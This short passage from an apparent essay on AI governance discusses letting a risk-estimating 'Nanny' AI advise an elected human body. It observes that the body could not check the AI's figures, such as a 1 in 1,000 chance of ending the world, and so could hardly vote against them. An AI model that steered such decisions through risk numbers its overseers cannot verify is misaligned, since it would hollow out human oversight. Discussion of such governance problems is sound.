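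One option is to let the Nanny estimate the risks while an elected human body decides which to accept, much as WHO's experts assess a drug before governments vote on it. Humans would then keep the moral decision, and scientists could argue their case before people who understood them. But the elected body would depend on the Nanny for nearly everything it knew about the danger. If the Nanny said that a project had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the world, the members would hardly dare to vote for it, and they could not check the number.
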